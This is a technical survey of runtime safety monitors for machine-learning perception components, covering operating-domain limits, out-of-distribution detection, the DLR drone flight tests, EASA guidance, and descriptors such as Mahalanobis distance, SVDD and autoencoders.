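# Runtime Safety Monitors for Machine-Learning Components: Checking Inputs, Watching Activations and Learning from Rejected Cases

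## What a runtime monitor is and what it checks

A runtime monitor is a component that runs beside a trained machine-learning model and decides, for each input, whether the rest of the system may use the model's output. It is also called a supervisor or safety cage. The monitored model might be a neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images, or one that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. If the monitor accepts the output, it goes on to the components that steer or brake. If the monitor rejects it, the system has to do something else, such as handing control to a human.

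In the landing case, the network locates the corners of the runway in the image, and a computer works out the aircraft's position from those corners and the runway's known geometry. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, point out that the camera is typically several kilometres from the runway, so the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. An error of more than two pixels can then shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres.

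### Why a trained model needs a monitor

Engineers of conventional safety-critical software write down what each part must do and check the code against it. A neural network has no such written specification. Its designers collect labelled examples, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training examples as an incomplete specification of the component, since nobody can collect data for every possible input. The network may also learn a pattern that its designers never intended. The report describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background.

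Testing catches some of this, but a test set from the same source would contain the same snowy bears, so the system would pass. According to DO-178C, the standard for commercial aerospace software, testing alone cannot show that even ordinary programs are free of errors, and Valentin and colleagues consider the problem worse for learned ones. Formal proof is of little help at present. According to the National Academies, existing methods can certify a network against some narrowly bounded changes to the pixels, but they do not scale to large networks.

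A network can also be wrong with high confidence. A classifier, which assigns each input to one of several classes, computes a score for every class and converts the scores into confidence values with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The values add up to 1 and look like probabilities. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that softmax is only a normalisation and often yields overconfident predictions. For example, a network trained on cats and dogs might score a picture of a frog 6 for cat and 2 for dog. Softmax turns these scores into 98% confidence in cat, because it has to divide the full 100% between the two classes.

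Let f(x) be the model's output on input x and Ω(x) the correct output. A perfect monitor rejects exactly when f(x) ≠ Ω(x). We can check this condition on a labelled test set, but not in flight, where Ω(x) is unknown and the model is being used to find it. A real monitor therefore has to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the aircraft is where the designers assumed it would be, or whether the image looks like the training images.

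### From explicit rules to monitors fitted to data

Runtime monitoring comes from dependability engineering, which aims to keep systems safe when parts of them fail, and was used there before it was applied to neural networks. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* describes the monitor as a separate safety channel that observes part of the system and can trigger a safe action. Engineers begin with a risk analysis and write the hazards down formally. They then use a model checker, a program that searches the states a formal description allows, to derive rules that keep the system out of hazardous states. In *SMOF*, Machin, Guiochet and colleagues (2016) generate such rules from safety margins. LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory behind the project, explains that the rules refer to variables the monitor can observe.

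Ferreira and colleagues give an example of how well this works when the sensor is simple. A mobile robot must not collide with a human. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor compares it with the robot's braking distance, both of which the system can measure.

Emergency braking in a car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down a little for another moving vehicle. A laser cannot tell the two apart, so a rule based on it would stop the car for everything it detected. A camera captures the difference, but its signal consists of red, green and blue values. The car needs a neural network because no one knows how to write "there is a pedestrian" as a condition on those values. Safety engineers can't write rules about the network's internal numbers either, because they can't specify what a given number should be.

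So researchers turned to monitors fitted to data. Such a monitor typically learns a boundary around normal data from the training set alone, with no examples of dangerous inputs. At runtime it rejects whatever falls outside that boundary. Explicit rules still suit position, speed and other quantities with a plain meaning, and they are easier to verify and certify than fitted boundaries.

### Three regions of the input space

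Whether an input is "outside" depends on which boundary is meant. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three regions in the space of all possible inputs, which for a camera model means all possible images.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers designed the model. For the runway detector of Dario and colleagues, these include clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside an approach cone that extends three nautical miles out and four degrees to either side. An image taken in fog is outside the ODD, regardless of the model's output.

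The *training distribution* covers the inputs one would get by drawing more examples from the same source as the training data. If an aircraft is well inside the cone on a clear day but its camera is out of focus, the blurred images are still inside the ODD, which has no condition on focus. They are nevertheless out-of-distribution (OOD), because the training set has no blurred images.

The *model scope* is the set of inputs on which a given model produces an acceptable output. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the set of all x for which the model's output f(x) equals the correct output Ω(x). Retraining the network or changing its architecture changes the scope. If the model outputs a number or a box around an object, some error is unavoidable, so someone must first decide how much is acceptable. Inputs outside the scope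 are called out of model scope (OMS), and they can look ordinary. For example, a sharp image of a runway on a clear day, much like those in the training set, is OMS if the network draws its box around the taxiway.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) makes similar distinctions for a traffic-sign detector in a European car. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign with only a few training images is inside it but in a part that the data barely cover. The model may also have failed to learn a particular sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

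Dario and colleagues name one kind of monitor after each region and sort monitors by the signal each one uses. An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions. An OOD monitor checks the input against the training data without consulting the model. An OMS monitor uses the model's internal numbers or its output. Other papers use these terms differently. Much of the literature applies "OOD detector" to methods that read the model's internals, and Hodge and colleagues use "OOD" for all the cases on their map. Valentin and colleagues reserve "out-of-model-scope" for images in which the model has found too few features relevant to its task.

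### Why the regions do not coincide

The training data, the ODD and the model's competence do not all share the same boundary. Developers try to collect training data that represent the ODD, which is why Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside it. But when they checked an existing set of 12,212 synthetic runway images against the landing cone, only about 64% fell within it, and they removed the rest before training.

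The gap between training distribution and model scope is harder to close, because a model can fail on inputs that resemble its training data and often generalises to inputs that don't. In 2022 Guérin and colleagues brightened images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured the accuracy of an image classifier. It was 93.7% on the original images, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. The factor at which the images leave the training distribution is a matter of convention, and a monitor that rejects everything from factor 2 upwards discards many correct outputs.

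Conversely, models can fail on familiar inputs. The same classifier got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. Adversarial attacks exploit this weakness by imperceptibly altering an image to cause an error.

Guérin and colleagues then asked how much a perfect OOD detector would improve safety. They simulated one using the known source of each image. Across 54 combinations of dataset and network, it regularly missed errors. Even in the most favourable setting, where the OOD images showed classes unknown to the model and so were all misclassified, the median share of errors it caught was below 93%.

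That figure depends on how many novel images the test contains, and it probably overstates the detector's value in operation, where novel inputs are hopefully rare. If a classifier errs on 6% of familiar images and every novel image counts as an error, a test with 10,000 of each produces 10,600 errors, and perfect OOD detection catches 94% of them. With 500 novel images, it catches 45%.

Later work has mostly accepted this argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown* (2024) evaluates a monitor solely by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, and in Dario and colleagues' runway test, an OOD monitor used alone missed most of the detector's errors. The training distribution is still a useful proxy for the model scope, which nobody can observe directly. Although the distribution's boundary is vague, a monitor can estimate at runtime how far an image lies from the training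 data.

### Covariate and semantic shift

Inputs can differ from the training data in appearance or in content. *Covariate shift* is a change in appearance. The probability p(x) of meeting a given input changes, but p(y|x), the probability of label y given that input, stays the same, so a runway seen through haze should still be labeled a runway. Covariate shift can also occur when a model trained on daytime data is used at night, or when a sensor begins to add noise.

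*Semantic shift* is a change in what the scene contains or in what the labels mean. Hodge and colleagues distinguish label shift, where a new class appears, from concept shift, where the input distribution p(x) stays the same but the correct label for some inputs changes. Ferreira and colleagues use "semantic shift" for known classes in unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained on summer data. They call entirely new classes "novelty". Dario and colleagues count both new classes and unfamiliar forms of known classes as semantic shift.

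The two cases need different detectors. Fog and blur alter measurable properties of an image, such as its brightness or number of edges, so simple statistics can often detect them. An image of the overturned truck may have ordinary brightness, so a monitor needs some representation of what the image shows to notice the truck. Noise removal or a backup camera may help the system handle a covariate shift such as fog, but neither helps with the truck.

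### False alarms and misses

A monitor can itself be wrong in two ways. It raises a *false alarm* when it rejects an output that was right, and it commits a *miss* when it accepts an output that was wrong. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced measures for what the monitor gains and what it costs. In the simplest case, where each input stands alone, each measure is a share of all inputs:

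| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Normal operation | False alarm (availability cost) |
| **Model wrong** | Miss (residual hazard) | Error caught (safety gain) |

Because of the mismatch between the regions, an OOD monitor raises false alarms when a model generalises beyond its training data and misses errors the model makes on familiar inputs. A monitor that rejected everything would remove the residual hazard but make the system unusable. This trade-off is severe in practice. In the runway test, three monitors together caught about half of the detector's errors, but they also rejected 31% of all images even though the detector had handled those images correctly.

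### The order of the checks

Some signs are available before the model runs, and others arise only while it runs. A neural network consists of layers. The first layer takes in the pixel values, and each later layer takes in the previous layer's output. In a basic network, each layer contains many neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights set in training, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*, and the activations of one layer form a vector. Early layers stay close to the raw detail of the image, while later ones carry more of the network's interpretation. The runway model of Valentin and colleagues, a more elaborate type of network, divides an image into 256 patches and ends up with a vector of 384 numbers for each.

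Dario and colleagues arrange their monitors in series:

1. The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude, which other sensors supply, with the limits of the landing cone.
2. The OOD monitor compares properties of the raw image with those of the training images.
3. The model runs.
4. The OMS monitor examines the activations or the output, for instance whether a late layer's vector resembles those that accompanied correct detections in training.

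If either of the first two steps rejects an input, the system does not need to run the model. Those steps also come first because a monitor that uses the model's activations works less well when a corrupted image disturbs the model. In the runway test, such a monitor caught relatively few of the errors that corrupted images caused. The input monitors avoid this weakness because they are independent of the model, but for the same reason they contain no information about which inputs the model handles poorly.

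Output checks are closest to what the rest of the system will use, and some need no access to the network's internals. One such check looks for detected objects that appear and disappear between video frames. But the output holds much less detail than the layers before it. Valentin and colleagues read the guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as calling for monitoring of the input, the internal representation and the output.

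All of these checks rely on imperfect information. The National Academies note that when a system uses computer vision to check for fog and determine whether it is still inside its operating domain, the check is subject to computer vision's errors. Novelty detectors can also fail because networks tend to represent only the aspects of an image that their training task required. If every truck in the training data was upright, training did not reward the network for representing a truck's orientation, so the activations for an overturned truck may look normal.

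## Stating the operating conditions as limits a monitor can check

An ODD monitor can check only conditions that engineers have written as limits on something the system measures. A pilot can follow an instruction such as "good visibility and not too high", but a monitor needs the height as a number, a sensor that supplies it, and the values at which to reject an input. EASA's 2024 guidance defines the ODD as a set of operating parameters, each with the range and distribution for which engineers designed the model. The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another.

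The German Aerospace Center (DLR) wrote such limits for an air taxi and tested them in flight. An air taxi lands on a small pad in a city and must not land while anyone is standing there. A neural network therefore searches images from a downward-facing camera for people and draws a box around each one it finds. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the network and its monitor on a six-rotor drone that stood in for the air taxi.

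### Limits of the aircraft and limits of the model

A drone can fly safely in conditions where its person detector is of little use. EASA therefore separates the ODD, which applies to the model, from the *operational domain* (OD), which applies to the whole system. It expects developers to trace each ODD parameter to the matching OD parameter where there is one. For the demonstrator, Torens and colleagues chose these limits:

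| Condition | Aircraft (OD) | Person detector (ODD) | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | GPS and a terrain map |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Flight controller |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | Attitude of the aircraft |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | GPS |
| Light | Daylight | No limit listed | No dedicated sensor |
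| Weather | Good | No limit listed | No dedicated sensor |

At 80 m the drone is well within its own limits, but a person on the ground covers far fewer pixels than at 40 m, and the detector is outside its ODD.

The aircraft has to descend below the lower limit of 20 m to land, and the detector's output is not considered trustworthy there. The search for people must therefore finish before the aircraft gets that low, and the system needs another way to detect a person who walks onto the pad afterwards.

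### From a condition to a rule

Engineers first list the conditions that change the model's input enough to affect its output. For the person detector, the camera's height determines how many pixels a person covers, and high speed can blur the image. Tilting the camera shows people from the side rather than from above. The background also matters, since a network trained on people in fields may do badly in a city. Engineers can also derive this list more formally. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) starts from a description of how operators will use the aircraft, defines the OD, breaks the system into functions and then derives the model's ODD.

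Each condition on the list then needs a sensor that does not depend on the machine-learning model. GPS gives altitude relative to a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, so the DLR software subtracts the terrain elevation at the drone's position to get its height above the ground. The monitor works out the camera angle from the aircraft's attitude, which is possible only while the camera sits at a known angle to the airframe. For the background, it uses a geofence, a virtual boundary around a permitted area. This checks only the drone's position, so it relies on the team's assumption that the airfield's concrete would look much the same everywhere inside the boundary.

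Torens and colleagues set their ranges from the available training data and engineering judgement. They had planned to collect images between 20 and 50 m. They regularly flew their drones at up to 10 m/s, and the first images at those speeds were clear. They estimated that the drone would tilt by up to 10 degrees as it sped up and slowed down. They did not set any of these limits by measuring where the detector's accuracy breaks down. This approach seems common. For *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners, mostly from the car and telecommunications industries. They list among the practitioners' difficulties that the design domain depends on whatever data are available.

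Limits set separately for each parameter can still allow bad combinations. While the shutter is open, the drone covers a distance proportional to its speed v, and each pixel shows a stretch of ground proportional to the height h. Motion blur in pixels is therefore proportional to v/h. At 10 m/s, it is 2.5 times as strong at 20 m as at 50 m, although both cases are within the demonstrator's limits. A rule could account for this by limiting v/h or by allowing the full 10 m/s only above a certain height. The DLR team used simple boundary values for each parameter.

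The last step is to write the limits in a form that a program can evaluate during flight. The demonstrator's rule amounts to using the detector's output only if 20 m ≤ h ≤ 50 m, v ≤ 10 m/s, |θ| ≤ 10° (where θ is the camera angle) and the drone is inside the geofence. The team wrote the numerical limits in RTLola, a framework for monitoring data streams, which checks the values as they arrive from the flight controller. Further rules checked whether the drone stayed inside a tube around its planned route and reached each waypoint in time.

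### Twelve test flights

The team flew the drone at Cochstedt in October 2022, with mannequins in place of people. All twelve flights used the same waypoints. Planned heights ranged from 10 to 80 m, the speed was 5 or 15 m/s, and on two flights the camera pointed 45 degrees forward or backward. All these values were within the aircraft's limits, but six flights broke at least one of the detector's limits.

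The flights produced 6,993 images. Torens and colleagues picked 587 at random and drew boxes by hand around the 684 objects in them. They counted a detection as correct if the area shared by the network's box and the hand-drawn box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. *Precision* is the share of the network's boxes that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the marked objects that the network found.

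On all the labelled images, precision was 0.74 and recall was 0.51. The detector thus missed about 335 of the 684 objects and drew roughly 120 boxes that matched no object. When the team kept only the images within the ODD limits, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

This large improvement came from rules that anyone can read and check. But a recall of 0.87 means the detector still misses about one mannequin in eight in the conditions its engineers designed it for. The network handles up to 15 images a second, so a hovering drone gets several chances to find a person. How much this helps is uncertain, because consecutive images look alike and the detector may well fail on all of them for the same reason.

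The test also provides little evidence about whether the limits are in the right place. No flight plan had a height between 50 and 80 m, so the detector might work well at 60 m, or it might already be failing at 50 m. The published comparison applies all the limits together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes. It also omits the loss of availability from correct detections that the limits discarded.

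The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, so the drone flew its planned route whatever the monitor found. A safety switch marked the detector's results as trustworthy or not on a video stream for an operator on the ground. The monitor also shared an onboard computer with the network, whereas certification would require independent hardware. The flights therefore show that the limits separate better detections from worse ones, but not whether the monitor would have made a landing safer.

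### A blurred lens inside the limits

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so it met every limit on height, speed and angle. None of the sensors used to check those limits could detect the tape.

To find faults of this kind, the DLR monitor also measures the image itself. After interviewing experts on machine perception, the team chose four properties, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

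- *Brightness* is the mean grey value of all pixels divided by 255, the highest possible value. A very low result suggests underexposure and a very high one overexposure.
- *Saturation* is the mean strength of colour, also divided by 255. Haze can lower it.
- *Entropy* measures how widely the grey values are spread, and the team used it in place of contrast, which has no standard definition. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, the entropy is H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), summed over i from 0 to 255. The monitor divides H by 8, its maximum. A uniformly grey image scores 0. An image that is half black and half white has H = 1 and scores 0.125, and one that uses all 256 values equally scores 1.
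- *Edges* is the share of pixels at which brightness changes abruptly. A Laplace filter compares each pixel with its neighbours, and the monitor counts the pixels where the filter's result is at least 25 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Brightness, saturation and entropy were much the same with and without the tape, but the edge measure was at most 0.01 in the taped images and at least 0.1 in the others. Any limit between those values would have separated the two groups without error.

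The formulas help explain this result. Entropy depends only on how many pixels have each grey value, so shuffling an image's pixels would not change its entropy. Brightness and saturation are averages, so they ignore position too. Of the four measures, only the edge measure compares neighbouring pixels, and blur reduces the differences between them.

Still, this was one fault on one flight, and the team found the gap by analysing the recorded images. A lighter blur might fall inside the gap. The right limit also depends on the scene, since a blurred picture of a container yard may have more edges than a sharp picture of bare concrete. Torens and colleagues therefore distinguish fixed limits, which remove images too dark or blurred for reliable detection, from a comparison with the values in the training images. They also propose a joint comparison of all four properties that accounts for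 their correlations.

### Conditions without a sensor or a record

Weather is harder to handle than the tape, a fault the team had introduced deliberately. The demonstrator's OD requires good weather, but no sensor on the drone measures it, and the detector's ODD has no entry for it. If it began to rain while the drone was hovering at 40 m, every rule on position, speed and angle would still hold. Haze or drops on the lens might change the image properties, but all the flights took place in good daylight, so nobody has tested this on the demonstrator. Similarly, the ODD monitor for Dario and colleagues' runway detector does not check for the clear daylight that the ODD requires.

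"Good weather" is hard to check because it has no defined limit. One developer told Heyn and colleagues that his team had to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. A monitor could check visibility in metres or rainfall in millimetres per hour if the requirement set limits in those units.

Besides adding a rain sensor, developers would need to know how hard it was raining when each training image was taken. Without that record, they can't tell which intensities the training data cover, so they can't set a range to compare the sensor's readings with. They also can't calculate recall separately for wet and dry images. Until both the sensor and the record are available, the people who decide whether to fly have to judge the rainfall themselves.

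### What EASA asks for

EASA's 2024 guidance is Issue 2 of its concept paper on artificial intelligence. It covers machine learning that assists people or works together with them, and Torens and colleagues quote the objectives that concern monitoring. The system should be able to monitor three things:

- whether its inputs are within the specified boundaries, in both range and distribution
- whether its outputs are within the specified performance boundaries
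- whether the model's outputs reach the specified level of confidence.

Other objectives are to detect out-of-distribution inputs, record operational data, and warn users about unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to respond.

The first objective covers distribution as well as range, so checking minimum and maximum values does not fully meet it. Suppose 95% of the training images come from heights between 35 and 45 m. An aircraft that always flies at 21 m stays above the 20 m minimum, but the detector was trained on very little data from around that height.

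Both of the demonstrator's monitors check inputs, so its objectives on outputs and confidence remain open. Confidence is harder to specify than outputs, because a network's confidence values can be high even when it is wrong. The practitioners in Heyn and colleagues' study did not know which confidence score to use or what value to require. One of them, a safety manager, agreed that confidence was important and then asked what could actually go wrong.

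EASA describes the concept paper, which is not law, as a first set of objectives that applicants can use until formal rules exist. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a second proposal was to follow in 2026 and build the general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. In June 2026 the agency released a draft of Issue 3 for comment, which extends the guidance to advanced automation and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). An EASA (2026) conference paper written for September still presents both the specifications and Issue 3 as proposals.

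The matching industry standard, designated both ED-324 and ARP6983, is late. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is writing it with SAE International. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. The web page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and three supporting reports are due in mid-2027. Developers can therefore see what the regulator is likely to expect, but they have no finished standard on how to comply.

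### Limits derived from recorded data

Hand-written limits suit a drone with four parameters, but with more parameters, the dependencies between them soon become too numerous for experts to write down. Another group at DLR has tried to obtain the limits from data instead. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from recorded operating states, each a list of parameter values such as height and speed, and treats the space around each state as familiar.

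For a new state x, the method first calculates how close it is to each recorded state xᵢ:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

This *affinity* is 1 at the recorded state itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ sets how fast it falls along each parameter. Recorded states with close neighbours get a wide region of influence and isolated ones a narrow region, so a single odd recording adds little to the ODD. The method then combines all the affinities:

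α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two recorded states each give an affinity of 0.6 and the rest are too far away to matter, α(x) is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The new state is inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, developers hold back some of the valid recordings and decide what share of future valid states they will accept wrongly excluding, such as 10%. If they also have examples of states that must stay outside, the method shrinks the most influential regions until the affinity at each of those examples is low enough.

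Such a region can have dents and holes, so it can exclude combinations of height and speed that are physically impossible or unsafe. The usual alternative is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data. Christensen and colleagues compared the two on a system that warns pilots of collisions. They removed one region from the recorded states and tested how often each method wrongly counted points from it as inside the ODD. The convex hull did so for 54.7% of the points and the new method for 4.2%. When the new method also received examples from the forbidden region, its error rate fell to 0.55%.

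However, the method rejects many permitted conditions. The team tested it on the vertical and horizontal parts of the collision-avoidance system against a known ODD, with the threshold set to exclude 10% of valid states. More than 99% of the accepted states were inside the known ODD. But the method accepted only 59% of the permitted test states for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recordings did not cover large areas of the ODD. The 10% figure applies only to new states from the same source as the recordings, whereas half of the test states were spread evenly over the whole parameter range and a little beyond it.

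More fundamentally, the method finds where data are plentiful, which is not necessarily where the model is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the ODD includes unsafe conditions that occur in the recordings and excludes harmless ones that do not. The method also cannot make up for a missing sensor, because its states contain only recorded parameters. They offer the method as a supplement to expert judgement, and it is probably most useful for revealing dependencies that the experts overlooked.

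### Warning before the limit

A rule that rejects at 50 m gives no warning at 49 m, although a few seconds' notice is valuable if a pilot has to take over. The simplest remedy is to add a second, narrower set of limits that triggers an alert. Torens and colleagues suggest several warning levels, which a designer can set according to how long a person or a backup system takes to react. If an aircraft climbs at 2 m/s and a handover takes five seconds, the alert would have to come at 40 m. When limits are derived from data, a falling affinity can also provide early warning.

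Fixed margins work less well when the danger depends on how several quantities change together. Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, proposed learning the monitor from examples. Their monitor treats the model as a black box and uses a sequence of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave its ODD, by which they mean the conditions under which using the model does not endanger the system. Training repeatedly searches for cases that the current monitor predicts wrongly and uses them as examples for the next version. They tried it on an autonomous driving task. Torfah, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Monitor Ensembles for Operational Design Domains*, combined several monitors. Cluitmans (2025), in the bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*,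 studied human-readable predictors built from yes-or-no questions.

A learned predictor might give some protection against a condition that has no sensor, if the condition affects quantities the system does measure. A wet road, for example, could lengthen braking distances. But the predictor is itself trained on data, and it can fail in situations its examples did not cover. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their method for this reason, since such a detector would need its own safety case and ODD.

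## Describing the training data so that unfamiliar inputs can be recognised

A monitor needs a description of the training images to detect faults such as the tape on the drone's lens. This *data descriptor* can be as simple as a range for one measured property or as complex as a second neural network. Developers fit it before deployment, and the monitor then computes how far each new input departs from it.

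### One property at a time

The simplest descriptor treats every property separately. Torens and colleagues calculate brightness, saturation, entropy and edges for each training image, which gives four collections of numbers between 0 and 1. To each collection they fit a beta distribution, a curve over that interval with two parameters that set where it peaks and how wide it is. They cut off the tail at a chosen quantile, beyond which they consider the training data too sparse for the network to be trusted. At runtime, the monitor computes the same four numbers for each new image and compares each with its cut-offs.

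Such cuts work well for detecting gross faults. One cause of shift that Hodge and colleagues list is a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. If the training data cover 60 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit, a reading of 25 is far in the tail, although it is a sensible temperature in Celsius.

However, false alarms add up when each property has its own cutoffs. Suppose the monitor cuts off 1% at each end of each distribution, so that each check accepts 98% of familiar images. If the monitor rejects an image when any property is out of range, and the four properties are independent, it accepts 0.98⁴ = 92.2% of familiar images and rejects about 7.8%. On a camera stream of 15 familiar images a second, that averages more than one false alarm per second. With twenty independent properties, the monitor would reject about a third of familiar images.

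Developers can compensate by cutting less from each tail. With four independent properties, cutting about 0.25% from each tail keeps the total at 2%. But in a training set of 2,000 images, only five lie beyond such a cut, so its position depends on a few images or on how well the fitted curve matches the data in the tail.

Real image properties are seldom independent. If the same few images are extreme in all four properties, the alarms coincide and the total alarm rate can be as low as 2%. Dependence also means that checking each property separately can miss an unfamiliar image, because an image can have an ordinary value for every property and still combine them in a way that no training image does.

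### Unusual combinations

Suppose entropy and the number of edges have a correlation of 0.9 in the training images, because detailed scenes have a lot of both and plain scenes have little of either. A blurred picture of a container yard keeps most of its spread of grey values but loses its edges, so its entropy might be two standard deviations above the mean and its edge measure two below. If both properties are normally distributed, the 1% cuts are 2.33 standard deviations from the mean, so the image passes both.

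The *Mahalanobis distance* takes the correlation into account:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of property values for the new image, μ is the list of their means in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each property varies and how each pair varies together. For two properties measured in standard deviations from their means, z₁ and z₂, with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

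D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

For the blurred yard, z₁ = 2 and z₂ = −2, so D² = 15.2/0.19 = 80 and D is about 8.9. For a sharp image of an unusually detailed scene, z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 2, so D² = 0.8/0.19 = 4.2 and D is about 2.1. The straight-line distance from the mean is 2.8 in both cases, so it would not separate them.

A single cut-off on D also keeps alarms from accumulating, since it fixes the overall share of familiar images that the monitor rejects. With two normally distributed properties, 1% of familiar images have a distance above about 3. Torens and colleagues place the cut-off where too few training images remain to justify trust in the network. They note that a stricter cut-off should improve the detections that remain but leaves the aircraft without a detection more often.

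The formula describes the training data as one cloud around one centre. If half the training images show pale concrete and the other half dark grass, the mean brightness lies between the two. An image of that in-between brightness would score as perfectly typical, even if the training set contained nothing like it. The formula has the same weakness when applied to a network's activations, although these form different clouds.

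### The smallest sphere around the data

Another approach is to draw a boundary around the data without assuming a distribution. The *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025) says the main attraction of such methods is that they need no such assumption. The best known is *support vector data description* (SVDD), which Tax and Duin introduced in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors* (1999) as a search for the smallest sphere around a set of objects. In *Support Vector Data Description* (2004), they defined a good description as one that contains the data and as little empty space as possible.

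A sphere that had to contain every training image would be at the mercy of one mislabelled or corrupted picture. SVDD therefore lets some images lie outside, at a price. Carlevaro and Mongelli (2022), in *A New SVDD Approach to Reliable and Explainable AI*, set out the optimisation problem for a sphere with centre a and radius R:

minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ
subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training point xᵢ

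The *slack* ξᵢ is the amount by which the squared distance of point i from the centre exceeds R², and it is zero for points inside the sphere. The penalty C weights slack against the size of the sphere, so a higher C gives a larger sphere that takes in more of the distant points.

In the solution, the centre is a weighted sum of training points, a = Σ αᵢxᵢ, with weights that add up to 1. Points inside the sphere have weight 0, points on its surface have a weight between 0 and C, and points outside have weight C. At most 1/C points can therefore lie outside, so with C = 0.05 the sphere leaves out no more than 20 training images. The points with non-zero weights are the *support vectors*, and the monitor needs to store only these. At runtime, it computes the new input's squared distance from the centre and rejects the input if this exceeds R².

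Few datasets are spherical, but SVDD can fit other shapes because the calculation uses the data only through inner products xᵢ·xⱼ, which developers can replace with a *kernel*, a function that measures the similarity of two points. This is equivalent to fitting the sphere in a higher-dimensional space, where its surface corresponds to a curved boundary around the original data. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance. With this kernel, the monitor accepts a new input z if Σ αᵢK(z, xᵢ), its weighted similarity to the support vectors, reaches a fixed value. The boundary can now surround the concrete images and the grass images separately and exclude the gap between them.

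The kernel width s determines how closely the boundary follows the data. If s is large, the boundary is almost a sphere again and encloses empty space. If s is small, many training points become support vectors, and the monitor rejects new images that differ only slightly from the training images. The training data offer limited help in choosing s because they contain only familiar inputs. A test on held-back data can show that the boundary rejects too many familiar inputs, but not that it accepts too many unfamiliar ones.

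Carlevaro and Mongelli use examples of unsafe inputs to fill this gap. They add a separate penalty for unsafe examples that lie inside the sphere, then shrink the radius until the share of unsafe test points inside falls below a chosen limit. On one artificial dataset, shrinking the radius reduced that share from 52% to 9.5%. They warn that a region with no errors may be too small to be useful, just as driving very slowly can avoid collisions but may be impractical.

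### Autoencoders and the SMIRK emergency brake

All the descriptors so far depend on someone choosing which properties to measure, whereas an *autoencoder* works directly from the pixels. It consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs an approximation of the image from that list. Training minimises the reconstruction error, usually the mean squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels. Because the short list cannot hold everything, the networks have to exploit regularities in the training images. The hope is that they will reconstruct images without those regularities poorly, so the monitor rejects an input when its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

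SMIRK, an emergency-braking system, shows how this works in a complete design. It runs in a driving simulator and brakes for pedestrians on rural roads in clear daylight. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the software, the data and the full safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

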